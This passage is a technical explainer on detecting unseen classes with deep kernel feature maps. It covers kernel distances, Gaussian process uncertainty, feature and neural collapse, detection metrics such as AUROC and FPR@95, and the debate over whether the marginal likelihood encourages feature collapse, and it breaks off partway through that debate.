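# Classes unseen in training in learned kernel feature spaces: where they land, how to detect them and what can be guaranteed

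## Kernels, feature maps and the detection of unseen classes

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that studies how to recognise inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A neural network trained to sort photographs into cats, trucks and aeroplanes will give a photograph of a dog one of those three labels, because those are its only possible outputs, and it may do so with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier should flag the photograph so that a person can look at it.

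Many detectors identify unseen classes by distance. The network turns each image into a vector, usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers from one of its last layers. The detector compares a new image's vector with those of the training images and flags the image if its vector lies far from all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gave images of dogs to a network trained on cats but not dogs. The dogs' vectors largely overlapped with the cats', because training had not rewarded the network for separating the two.

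### Kernels and the distance they define

A kernel is a function k that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are, subject to one condition. There must be some map Φ from inputs to vectors such that

k(x, x') = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x')⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up). Φ is the feature map of the kernel, and the space it maps into is the feature space. For inputs with two coordinates, for instance, the function k(x, x') = (x₁x₁' + x₂x₂')² is a kernel, because it equals the inner product of the vectors (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and (x₁'², √2·x₁'x₂', x₂'²).

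Φ is usually left implicit. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives a test for whether a symmetric function k has a feature map that doesn't require finding one. For any finite set of inputs, the pairwise similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ) form a matrix called the Gram matrix. The function k is positive definite if the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the inputs and the real numbers c. A symmetric function has a feature map exactly when it is positive definite. If Φ exists, the sum is the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢΦ(xᵢ), so it cannot be negative. For the other direction, Hofmann and colleagues construct Φ from k, and its feature space may have infinitely many dimensions.

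A kernel measures similarity, and a detector needs distance. Expanding the squared distance between two images under Φ gives

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x')‖² = k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x').

One can therefore compute distances in feature space from three kernel values, without coordinates. *A Gentle Introduction to the Kernel Distance* (Phillips and Venkatasubramanian, 2011) describes the squared distance as the two self-similarities minus twice the cross-similarity, which simplifies to 2(1 − k(x, x')) when every input has similarity 1 to itself. The paper also shows why positive definiteness matters. A similarity that equals 1 for points at most 2 apart and 0 otherwise looks plausible but is not positive definite, and for two particular sets of three points the analogous formula for sets gives a squared distance of −2.

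The kernel that turns up most often in this field is the squared exponential, also known as the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²).

The constant ℓ is the length-scale, the unit in which the kernel measures distance. Two points one length-scale apart have similarity 0.61, and two points three length-scales apart have similarity 0.01. Beyond that the kernel distance hardly grows, because 2(1 − k) cannot exceed 2. If ℓ is too small, even a new photograph of a cat counts as far from every training cat, and if ℓ is too large, nothing counts as far. Definitions of the constant vary. Phillips and Venkatasubramanian divide by σ² where the formula above has 2ℓ², so a value copied from one codebase into another may be off by a factor of √2.

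### Deep kernels

On raw images this kernel works badly. Shift a photograph by a few pixels and the pixel-by-pixel distance can be large although the picture is the same to any human eye. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, pass the inputs through a neural network f first and apply a standard kernel to its outputs:

k_deep(x, x') = k(f(x), f(x')).

A deep kernel applies a kernel k to the outputs of a neural network f, giving k(f(x), f(x′)). It is positive definite whenever k is, because its Gram matrix at x₁, x₂, … is the Gram matrix of k at f(x₁), f(x₂), …. Wilson and colleagues train the weights of f and the length-scale of k together by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets given the kernel's settings. A common alternative is to train f as an ordinary classifier and add the kernel afterwards.

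A deep kernel contains two maps, f and Φ. Kernel textbooks reserve the name "feature map" for Φ, which follows from the formula for k. With the squared exponential kernel, Φ never maps two different vectors to the same point, because the kernel's value is 1 only at distance zero. Two different inputs can therefore end up at the same point only if f, the map shaped by training, sends them there. From here on, "feature map" means f, and "feature space" means the space of its outputs.

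If f(x) = f(x'), then the deep kernel returns similarity 1 and distance 0, however different x and x' look. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term feature collapse for when f maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

### Uncertainty from a Gaussian process

Wilson and colleagues use their deep kernel inside a Gaussian process, a probability model for an unknown function. The model treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel, so that similar inputs tend to have similar values. For a new input x* it returns a prediction and a variance. The variance is

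k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*,

where K is the Gram matrix of the training inputs, k* lists the similarities between x* and each of them, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the noise in the training targets. With a single training point and k(x, x) = 1, the matrices become plain numbers and the expression reduces to

1 − k²/(1 + s²),

with k now the similarity between x* and that one point. The 1 is the prior variance, the uncertainty before any data. As similarity falls to zero, the variance climbs back to it. With s² = 0.1 the numbers run as follows.

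| Distance after f, in length-scales | Similarity k | Squared kernel distance | Predictive variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.73 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

Additional training points can only lower the variance, so a value near 1 means the input resembles no training point. The training targets do not appear in the formula and affect the variance only by influencing f, ℓ and s² during training.

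This behaviour is why Gaussian processes are attractive for detection. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with the usual last layer of a classifier, where confidence depends on the distance from the boundaries between classes. If an input lies far from every training example but also far from every boundary, an ordinary classifier will be highly confident in its prediction.

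But every distance in the table is measured after f has been applied. If f maps a dog to the same vector as the training cat, the dog belongs in the top row, with a variance of 0.09, the lowest this one-point model can produce, even though the Gaussian process has computed everything correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore call for both an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance in feature space and a feature map whose distances correspond to meaningful differences between inputs. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process provides only the first.

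### Which inputs should raise the alarm

A class is known if the training data contains examples of it, and unseen otherwise. Most work on out-of-distribution detection concerns unseen classes, but the term also covers other changes in the data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates a change of class (semantic shift) from a change of appearance with the classes unchanged (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system shown a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with one that has to recognise familiar things in bad conditions at night.

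Distance from the training data does not separate new classes from known classes whose appearance has changed. A cat photographed in the dark may well land further from the training cats than a dog in daylight does, so the builder has to decide in advance what the detector should flag. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, which describes a benchmark for such detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write that most classifiers trained on dogs should still label a blurry dog as a dog. When they added known-class images with altered appearance to the test, every approach they tried had serious trouble. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical image classification, where a cautious system should reject anything that departs from its training conditions.

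Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. They apply this definition to pairs of input and label, so a new label is enough to satisfy it, but a detector receives only the input. If two diseases produced identical X-rays and the training data contained only one of them, the other would count as out-of-distribution, yet no detector could tell them apart.

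Unseen classes also differ in difficulty. Near unseen classes resemble the known ones, as a new dog breed resembles other breeds, while far ones do not, like handwritten digits when the known classes are X-rays. (People judge this resemblance, and it may not match distance in feature space.) In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near test sets differ from the training data only in class, while far ones also differ visibly in style. A detector may therefore do well on a far set largely because of the style. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the near sets of Zhang and colleagues contain photographs of other objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. They removed 1,203 images from one near set and 1,305 from one far set because these overlapped with the known classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, they found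 no clear division by meaning and grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" on that benchmark means hard for those detectors.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold λ. The score might be the distance to the closest training vector or the variance of a Gaussian process. In what follows, a higher score means a more unusual input. The false-alarm rate is the share of known-class inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of unseen-class inputs that it flags. Lowering λ can raise both rates and cannot reduce either.

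AUROC and FPR@95 are the dominant summary measures in the literature. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random unseen-class input scores as more unusual than a random known-class input, an interpretation that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) helped make standard in this field. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the share of unseen-class inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs, so lower is better.

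Suppose three detectors each give 20 known-class images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, but differ in the scores they give to five images of dogs. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the known-class images, or 95%.

| Detector | Scores of the five dogs | AUROC | FPR@95 | Known images flagged when all dogs are caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6.5, 16.5, 18.5, 22, 25 | 0.80 | 60% | 70% |
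| B | 16.5 for all five | 0.80 | 100% | 20% |
| C | 0.5, then 22 for the other four | 0.80 | 20% | 100% |

For detector A, the five dogs outscore 6, 16, 18, 20 and 20 known images, which is 80 of the 100 pairs and gives an AUROC of 0.80. All three detectors have this same AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel would label "Good" on a rough scale that they call debatable. At the 95% threshold, however, detector C catches four of the five dogs, A catches two and B catches none. AUROC hides this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

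The last column is there because papers differ on which inputs count as positives when they compute FPR@95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts known-class inputs as the positives, which gives FPR@95 as defined above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. Zhang and colleagues count the unseen inputs as positives. Under their definition, FPR@95 is the share of known-class inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the unseen ones, which with five dogs means catching all five. Detector C is the best of the three under one definition and the worst under the other. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite each other but switch between the two definitions without saying so. AUROC does not have this problem,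 since Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unseen classes are in deployment. If detector A runs at the 95% threshold on 100,000 images, of which 100 are dogs, it flags 40 dogs and about 5,000 images of known classes, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images are dogs.

### What a builder has to find out

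When the detector misses a dog, the fault may lie in the feature map or in the score. If f maps dogs to the same place as cats, no score computed from the vectors can separate them. If f does keep them apart, the score may still miss the difference. Li and colleagues point out that only a few feature dimensions may separate a new class from the known ones, and in an ordinary distance, variation in all the other dimensions can obscure that difference. The remedies differ, so a builder needs to know both whether the map separates the new class and whether the score reflects that separation.

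Before the detector goes into use, its builder can usually measure the false-alarm rate, and under some conditions bound it, because fresh examples of the known classes are usually easy to get. The builder can't measure the detection rate in the same way, because it depends on where f maps examples of the unseen class, and the builder has none.

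## Predicting where an unseen class will land

Even without examples of an unseen class, a builder can make an educated guess about where f will send it, because the training labels largely determine which differences between inputs f preserves. Training preserves differences that help to tell the known classes apart, but it may leave other differences smaller than the ordinary variation within a known class, and a detector that measures distance will then miss them.

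### Feature collapse in two dimensions

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers. One known class lies around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0). The first coordinate determines the label, and the second varies slightly between examples, independently of the label. An unseen class lies at (1, 3), three units from the nearer known class and well outside the training data.

Take the squared exponential kernel with a separate length-scale for each coordinate:

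k(x, x') = exp(−(x₁ − x₁')² / 2ℓ₁² − (x₂ − x₂')² / 2ℓ₂²).

This is a simple example of a deep kernel. Its feature map divides each coordinate by its length-scale, f(x) = (x₁/ℓ₁, x₂/ℓ₂), and a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 then compares the results. Training determines ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.

With both length-scales at 1, the similarity between (1, 3) and (1, 0) is exp(−4.5), about 0.011. But two training examples of the same class usually differ a little in the second coordinate, which puts their similarity slightly below 1. Increasing ℓ₂ therefore fits the labels slightly better, and shortening it again would not improve the fit to any label. The table shows what happens to the unseen class as ℓ₂ grows while ℓ₁ stays at 1. The last column is the one-point predictive variance, now with s² = 0.01.

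| ℓ₂ | Where f sends (1, 3) | Similarity to (1, 0) | Predictive variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 0.011 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10 | (1, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 30 | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0.02 |

At ℓ₂ = 30, the unseen class has the same similarity to (1, 0) as a known-class input whose first coordinate is off by 0.1, so no sensible threshold would flag the unseen class and accept the known-class input.

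The classifier's accuracy does not reflect this, because the two known classes differ only in the first coordinate and their similarity to each other is 0.14 in every row. An unseen class at (4, 0) would also be well separated from the known classes. It too lies three units from the nearer one, but in the direction that the labels depend on, so its similarity to that class stays at 0.011 however long ℓ₂ becomes.

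If the second coordinate never varies in the training data, the data cannot determine ℓ₂. The difference x₂ − x₂' is then zero for every pair of training examples, so ℓ₂ drops out of the Gram matrix and the model fits the data equally well with ℓ₂ = 1 and ℓ₂ = 30. The length-scale stays at its initial value unless a regulariser changes it, so whether the detector catches the class at (1, 3) depends on a default setting in the code.

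Van Amersfoort and colleagues produced the same effect with a neural network in place of the two length-scales. Their known classes were two Gaussian blobs in the plane, and an unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line. A point from an area with no training data landed on top of one of the classes.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained two deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10 without constraining the feature map, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The two methods classified CIFAR-10 almost equally well, at 93.6% and 93.7%, but their AUROCs for detecting house numbers were 0.498 and 0.876. To a person, house numbers are far from every CIFAR-10 class, yet one method detected them no better than chance. The AUROC alone doesn't show whether the feature map or the score is at fault, but the researchers attribute the failure to the map. They also argue that maximising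 the marginal likelihood encourages feature collapse, a disputed claim discussed in the next section.

### What one step of training does to the features

The length-scale example has only two adjustable parameters. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) derives a related result for a small neural network.

Their network has one hidden layer, which outputs the feature vector F(x) = σ(Wᵀx). The matrix W starts random, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Each pair of known classes i and j has a random vector aᵢⱼ, and the network's output for that pair is the inner product of aᵢⱼ with F(x). The target is 1 for class i and −1 for class j, and the loss is the squared error. Training is a single gradient step on W.

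The important quantity is a vector βᵢⱼ for each pair of classes, which Yoo and colleagues call the spike direction. To compute it, add up the training inputs of class i, subtract those of class j and divide by the total number of training examples. If all classes are the same size, βᵢⱼ is the difference between the two class means divided by the number of classes. For a large training set, the gradient step changes W by almost exactly

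c₁ Σ βᵢⱼ aᵢⱼᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes and c₁ is a positive constant that depends on σ. So the weights of every neuron move by some combination of class-mean differences, and by very little else.

A new input x then has the features

F(x) = F₀(x) + s(x) + a small remainder.

F₀(x) is essentially the feature vector that the untrained, random network would have given. Training adds the spike component s(x), which is

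s(x) = Σₖ c₁ᵏcₖ (Σ (βᵢⱼᵀx) aᵢⱼ)^∘k.

Here ^∘k means raising each coordinate to the k-th power, and the constants cₖ again come from σ. The input x appears only in the inner products βᵢⱼᵀx. Ten known classes give 45 directions βᵢⱼ, one per pair, but these are all differences among ten class means, so they span at most nine dimensions. The trained part of the features does not depend on the component of x orthogonal to that span.

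Corollary 4.7 of the paper states the consequence for two inputs x₁ and x₂. If βᵀx₁ and βᵀx₂ approach the same value (for every pair of classes, when there are more than two), then, leaving the remainder aside,

‖s(x₁) − s(x₂)‖ → 0 and ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖ → ‖F₀(x₁) − F₀(x₂)‖.

In the two-dimensional example, β is (1, 0). The known class at (1, 0) and the unseen class at (1, 3) both have an inner product of 1 with it, so the spike component would not separate them. The class at (4, 0) has an inner product of 4. (The theorem concerns inputs with very many dimensions, so the example borrows only its geometry.)

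The two inputs don't end up at the same point, because the random part still differs. Yoo and colleagues tested how much separation that leaves. They took two inputs of equal length and trained networks on two classes centred at β and −β, for several choices of β. They then measured how fast the features moved apart as the angle between the inputs widened. This slope was 0.02 both when β was orthogonal to the inputs and when it pointed at the midpoint between them, because in each case the two inputs have the same inner product with β. The random part alone also has a slope of 0.02. Two choices of β that distinguished the inputs gave slopes of 0.22 and 0.36.

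In this model, training stretches other differences by a factor of ten or more but leaves the difference between the two inputs unchanged, rather than pushing the inputs together. That difference is negligible under a kernel whose length-scale suits the stretched distances, so a detector gets much the same result as in the length-scale example.

Yoo and colleagues study and measure how well a network trained on some classes separates other, unseen classes from one another, rather than how well it detects them. The corollary doesn't require both inputs to come from unseen classes, so we can infer that it also applies to one input from a known class and one from an unseen class, but their experiments do not test this.

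### Cohesion and separability

Yoo and colleagues also analyze whole classes, for the case of two known classes with Gaussian data. Cohesion is the expected inner product between the features of two independent inputs from the same class. Separability is minus the expected inner product between the features of inputs from two different classes. Both expectations also average over the random initial weights. For the spike component, the paper shows that cohesion and separability are each a polynomial in βᵀμ, where μ is the mean of an unseen class. The sign of βᵀμ, called the train-unseen similarity, indicates which of the two known classes the classifier would assign the unseen class to.

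They evaluated the polynomials numerically and found that cohesion grew with the size of βᵀμ. Separability grew if the two unseen classes fell on opposite sides of the boundary between the known classes, and shrank if both fell on the same side. So two unseen classes that the classifier would give the same label tend to overlap, and they overlap more the more strongly they resemble that known class. They did not prove this pattern in general, and say that it needs more work. Separability is also based on an inner product rather than a distance, so two vectors that point the same way have low separability even when one is much longer than the other. A distance-based detector could still tell them apart.

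The theory rests on assumptions that no deployed network meets. It assumes that the number of training examples, the input dimension and the width of the network all grow to infinity in fixed proportion. The network has two layers and is trained with one gradient step on a squared-error loss, and σ must have bounded derivatives. The data assumption is milder, since each class can have any mean provided its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. In simulations by Yoo and colleagues with more steps and more layers, cohesion still rose with train-unseen similarity. Separability mostly did too, but it fell at low similarity after many training steps and at high similarity in deeper networks. The second exception casts doubt on applying the result to a modern network when the unseen class is similar to the training classes.

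The experiments on real images therefore matter more than usual. Yoo and colleagues trained networks on four image collections (cars, birds, products and clothing). They then computed Recall@1 on classes the networks had not trained on. Recall@1 is the share of images whose nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class. These are the percentages for ResNet-18, a standard image network, with random initial weights.

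| Trained on | Unseen cars | Unseen birds | Unseen products | Unseen clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 27.0 | 8.9 | 27.7 | 19.8 |
| Birds | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| Products | 17.5 | 9.8 | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Clothing | 14.2 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 47.9 |

Every column has its highest value where the training and test collections match. Across all the networks and training sets tested, this held in 29 of 32 comparisons. In one of the exceptions, ResNet-50 with random initial weights separated unseen birds better after training on products (9.8%) than after training on other birds (6.6%).

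Adding vehicle classes from ImageNet to the car collection raised Recall@1 on unseen cars from 27.0% to 44.9%, but adding related classes barely improved results for products or clothing. Adding classes from all of ImageNet was not clearly better than adding only the related ones. That fits the theory, in which a training class helps only with inputs that its spike directions can distinguish.

They also tested the claim about unseen classes that share a label. From each group of unseen classes that the classifier assigned to the same known class, they kept one and removed the rest. In roughly four out of five comparisons, this raised Recall@1 more than removing the same number of classes at random. The average gain is small, and the paper reports it as 2.31 percentage points in the main text but 1.73 in an appendix.

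In a side measurement more relevant to detection, they computed the mean feature vector of each unseen class and found the known class whose mean pointed in the most similar direction. The match was usually closest when the unseen class came from the same collection as the training classes. For example, a network trained on cars usually places unseen cars closer in angle to the known cars than it places birds. This can make unseen cars harder to detect than birds, even though the same training separates the unseen cars from one another.

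### Neural collapse

Yoo and colleagues analyse the first step of training. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears at the end. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, describe it by four properties:

- The features of each known class gather around the mean of that class, with little variation left.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes sit at 120 degrees to one another.
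- The weight vector that the last layer uses for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse, which concerns the training examples of the known classes, is easy to confuse with feature collapse, which concerns unfamiliar inputs. A network can show either without the other.

K evenly spread class means span K − 1 dimensions. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so with ten known classes the means span nine dimensions and 503 remain. Under complete neural collapse, the training examples do not vary in those 503 directions, so they give no evidence about how far an unseen input should extend into them. The last layer's output does not depend on those directions either, because its weight vectors line up with the class means. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) uses the first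 and third properties of neural collapse to show that the training features converge to those weight vectors, up to scaling.

So an unseen class may land outside the span of the class means, where a detector can find it by looking at the right directions, or it may land on a class mean and be lost. Neural collapse does not determine which. The detection method *NECO* (2023) relies on the first outcome. It finds the main directions P in which the known-class features vary, and scores an input with feature vector h by

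‖Pᵀh‖ / ‖h‖,

the fraction of the vector's length that lies in the known-class subspace. (Here a low value means an unusual input.) The paper proves that the score is zero for the mean of the unseen-class features and non-zero for the training examples. But the proof assumes that the mean of the unseen-class features is orthogonal to every known class mean, which is most of what a builder would want to know. It also says nothing about individual inputs, whose features may lie far from that mean.

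*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) presents this orthogonality as an observation about trained networks. It is useful as an observation, but it can fail for any particular class, and it seems most likely to fail for an unseen class close to the training classes.

Harun and colleagues measured the average effect of neural collapse on detection. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, designed to discourage collapse in the main part of the network and encourage it in two extra layers near the end. They tested both parts on eight other image collections. The results for the VGG17 network were as follows.

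| Layer | FPR@95 on unseen classes | Error when a new classifier learns the unseen classes from these features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly collapsed | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| Strongly collapsed | 65.1% | 66.4% |

The collapsed layer is better for detection but worse for telling the new classes apart. Collapse may remove detail about what an unseen input is while preserving, on average, more of the difference between unseen and known inputs. The two layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, but a comparison at the same layer also links stronger collapse to better detection. Fixing the extra layers' weights in an evenly spread arrangement strengthened the collapse and lowered FPR@95 from 74.0% to 65.1%, though the better detector still accepted nearly two-thirds of the unseen images as known.

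Real networks also collapse less completely than the definition requires. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels until convergence. The features of each merged class appeared to have collapsed, but a clustering algorithm without access to the original labels recovered the ten classes from the small variation that remained.

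This helps detection, because a difference between classes can survive even when no label depends on it. Similarly, dividing by 30 in the length-scale example shrinks the gap between the classes without erasing it, and a score that rescales the features could restore it. But the network in this experiment had trained on images of all ten classes and lacked only the finer labels. The experiment therefore does not show whether the remaining variation would separate a class whose images the network had never trained on.

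### The familiarity hypothesis

Training on known classes produces features for the parts and textures of those classes, but it may produce none for the parts of a new object. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) builds on Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis that detectors succeed mainly because a new object lacks familiar features, rather than because new features are present.

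The mechanism is simplest for a detector that uses the classifier's logits, which are the weighted sums of features computed for each class before conversion to probabilities. Suppose each feature is positive when some pattern is present in the image and zero otherwise. A new object contains fewer of the patterns that count towards any known class, so even its largest logit is low. A detector that flags images with a low maximum logit will catch it, although no feature has responded to what is new about it.

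Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1 for each image. Images of known classes had about ten such features, and images of the other four classes had about six. Feature vectors of unseen classes also tend to be shorter and to lie nearer the centre of the space, with the known classes arranged around them.

Fewer active features could reflect different backgrounds, so they ran a second experiment to isolate the object. They used photographs annotated with object outlines, trained a network on eight classes and held out seven as unseen. They then blurred the object in each photograph and left the background unchanged. Any feature whose activation dropped must have depended on the object. Next, they measured how much each feature contributed to the fall in the logits on unseen images. Almost all the variation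 came from object features that count in favour of a known class and were weaker on these images. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, these features accounted for a fall of 6.2. Stronger activation of features that count against the class added 1.1, and everything else together added less than 0.2.

Blurring also tested whether hiding a familiar object makes it look new, as it should if a low score only means that familiar features are missing. The AUROC for telling unseen objects from known ones was 0.671 with sharp images. Blurring the known objects lowered it to 0.540, close to chance.

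The hypothesis also predicts that detection should improve when a network has more features that unseen images can fail to activate. In a test with ten known and ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 further classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The unseen images still activated fewer features than the known ones, so the detector apparently still relied on missing features. The improvement agrees with Yoo and colleagues' finding that additional related classes help.

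All this evidence concerns scores based on logits. A distance score responds to any change in the feature vector, so it can detect a new pattern if f has a feature for it. Otherwise, it has no advantage over a logit score.

The hypothesis implies that a detector will miss a new object that appears with enough familiar features. If a photograph contains both a known object and a new one, the known object activates all its usual features, the maximum logit stays high and the detector accepts the image. The same should happen when the familiar features belong to the new object itself. Sivaprasad and Fritz give an example in which rockets are the known class and aeroplanes are unseen. The aeroplanes land near the rockets in feature space, and a detector based on familiarity accepts them as normal.

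To catch such cases, Sivaprasad and Fritz add a second score that measures how much of the input the network's computation leaves unexplained. This cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on some hard benchmarks. At least some of the misses must therefore have occurred because information in the image or the network's earlier layers had no effect on the familiarity score.

### Guessing which classes are at risk

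*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confuse a new category, with high confidence, with a training category it closely resembles. Resemblance is a reasonable first guide to this risk, but the training labels allow a somewhat sharper guess because they indicate which kinds of resemblance matter.

1. For each pair of known classes, write down the visible properties that differ between them. Include backgrounds, since a network may tell aeroplanes from trucks by the sky. If f starts from a pretrained network, include the classes it trained on earlier.
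2. List the unseen classes that the system could plausibly meet, and name the known class that each one resembles most. Where the classes belong to a taxonomy, such as species or vehicle types, classes a few steps away in the tree are the obvious candidates.
3. Write down how each unseen class differs from that known class, and look for those properties in the list from step 1. If none of them is there, the class is at high risk.
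4. Check whether the unseen class has all the distinguishing features of the known class and merely adds something. If so, treat it as high risk even if the addition is conspicuous.
5. If the difference lies in a property that never varied in the training data, mark the risk as unknown. The labels cannot settle it.

For a network trained on cats, trucks and aeroplanes, the procedure might give the following.

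| Unseen class | Closest known class | Main difference | Do the known labels depend on it? | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | Cat | Shape of the muzzle and ears | No, fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a vehicle | High |
| Seaplane | Aeroplane | Floats under the body | No, and wings, tail and sky are all still there | High |
| Ship | Truck | No wheels | Yes, wheels help to tell trucks from cats | Lower |

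The guess for dogs agrees with the overlap between dogs and cats that Li and colleagues found. The guess for ships is less certain, because a network may not use every difference that the labels make useful. A network that recognises trucks by their large flat metal sides and ignores wheels could easily put a container ship among the trucks. Adding a known class also changes the table. If the training data included foxes, the shape of the muzzle would help to tell foxes from cats, and the risk for dogs should fall.

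## Training a deep kernel to preserve distances

Adding foxes to the training data would help with dogs only because both differ from cats in some of the same ways, and nobody can add a known class for every difference that might matter. A more general approach is to constrain f during training so that it cannot shrink any difference between inputs too far, even one that no label depends on. Deep kernel methods of this kind were developed partly out of concern that maximising the marginal likelihood may favour merging inputs, not just allow it.

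### What the marginal likelihood rewards

For N training examples with targets y, the log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process is

log p(y) = −½ log|K + s²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + constant,

where |·| is the determinant. The second term is the data fit. It is poor when the kernel treats two inputs as similar but their targets differ. The first term is the complexity penalty. Inputs that the kernel treats as nearly identical give the matrix nearly identical rows, which brings its determinant close to zero, so the penalty favours kernels that make inputs similar. For two inputs with similarity k the determinant is (1 + s²)² − k². With s² = 0.01, it falls from 1.02 at k = 0 to 0.02 at k = 1.

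This penalty discourages an ordinary Gaussian process from fitting noise, because the kernel has only a few settings and can make inputs more similar only by becoming smoother everywhere. A deep kernel can also use its network to move individual inputs around.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argued that training exploits this freedom. Most Gaussian process models multiply the kernel by an adjustable constant σ², the signal variance, which sets the typical size of the function's values. Write K = σ²K̂ and s² = σ²ŝ². The log marginal likelihood becomes

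−(N/2) log σ² − ½ log|K̂ + ŝ²I| − yᵀ(K̂ + ŝ²I)⁻¹y / 2σ² + constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = yᵀ(K̂ + ŝ²I)⁻¹y / N,

and at this value the data-fit term equals −N/2, whatever the kernel. Two fully trained kernels can therefore differ only in the complexity penalty, (N/2) log σ² + ½ log|K̂ + ŝ²I|. Ober and colleagues reason that training cannot reduce σ² much without spoiling the fit. It must then mainly reduce the log-determinant, which it can do by making all the inputs as similar as the network allows.

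On a one-dimensional regression problem with 200 points, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the formula predicts. The trained kernel's correlation between two reference points and all other inputs was close to 1 everywhere, whereas a standard Gaussian process gave a high correlation only to nearby inputs. The deep kernel's predictions were jagged and extrapolated wildly, and they overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error without a Gaussian process.

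On photographs of faces labelled with ages, increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 images per training step raised the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43 but lowered the test log-likelihood from −4.74 to −10.43. The objective was a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which usually replaces the marginal likelihood itself for large datasets. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels often work well because the noise from small batches limits the overfitting that maximizing the objective can cause.

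Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the argument to explain feature collapse. They show that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if f can map training inputs arbitrarily close together while the noise variance shrinks to zero. They conclude from this that the objective pushes inputs far from the training data onto the features of training inputs.

### The reply of 2025

Four years later the researchers who had introduced deep kernel learning disputed the argument. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept that the data-fit term becomes −N/2, but they point out that the fitted σ² is not a fixed number. It depends on the kernel and on the targets. Substituting the formula for σ² into the complexity penalty gives

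(N/2) log[yᵀ(K̂ + ŝ²I)⁻¹y / N] + ½ log|K̂ + ŝ²I|,

and the first part of this expression measures data fit. The reparametrisation moved the data fit into σ² without removing it.

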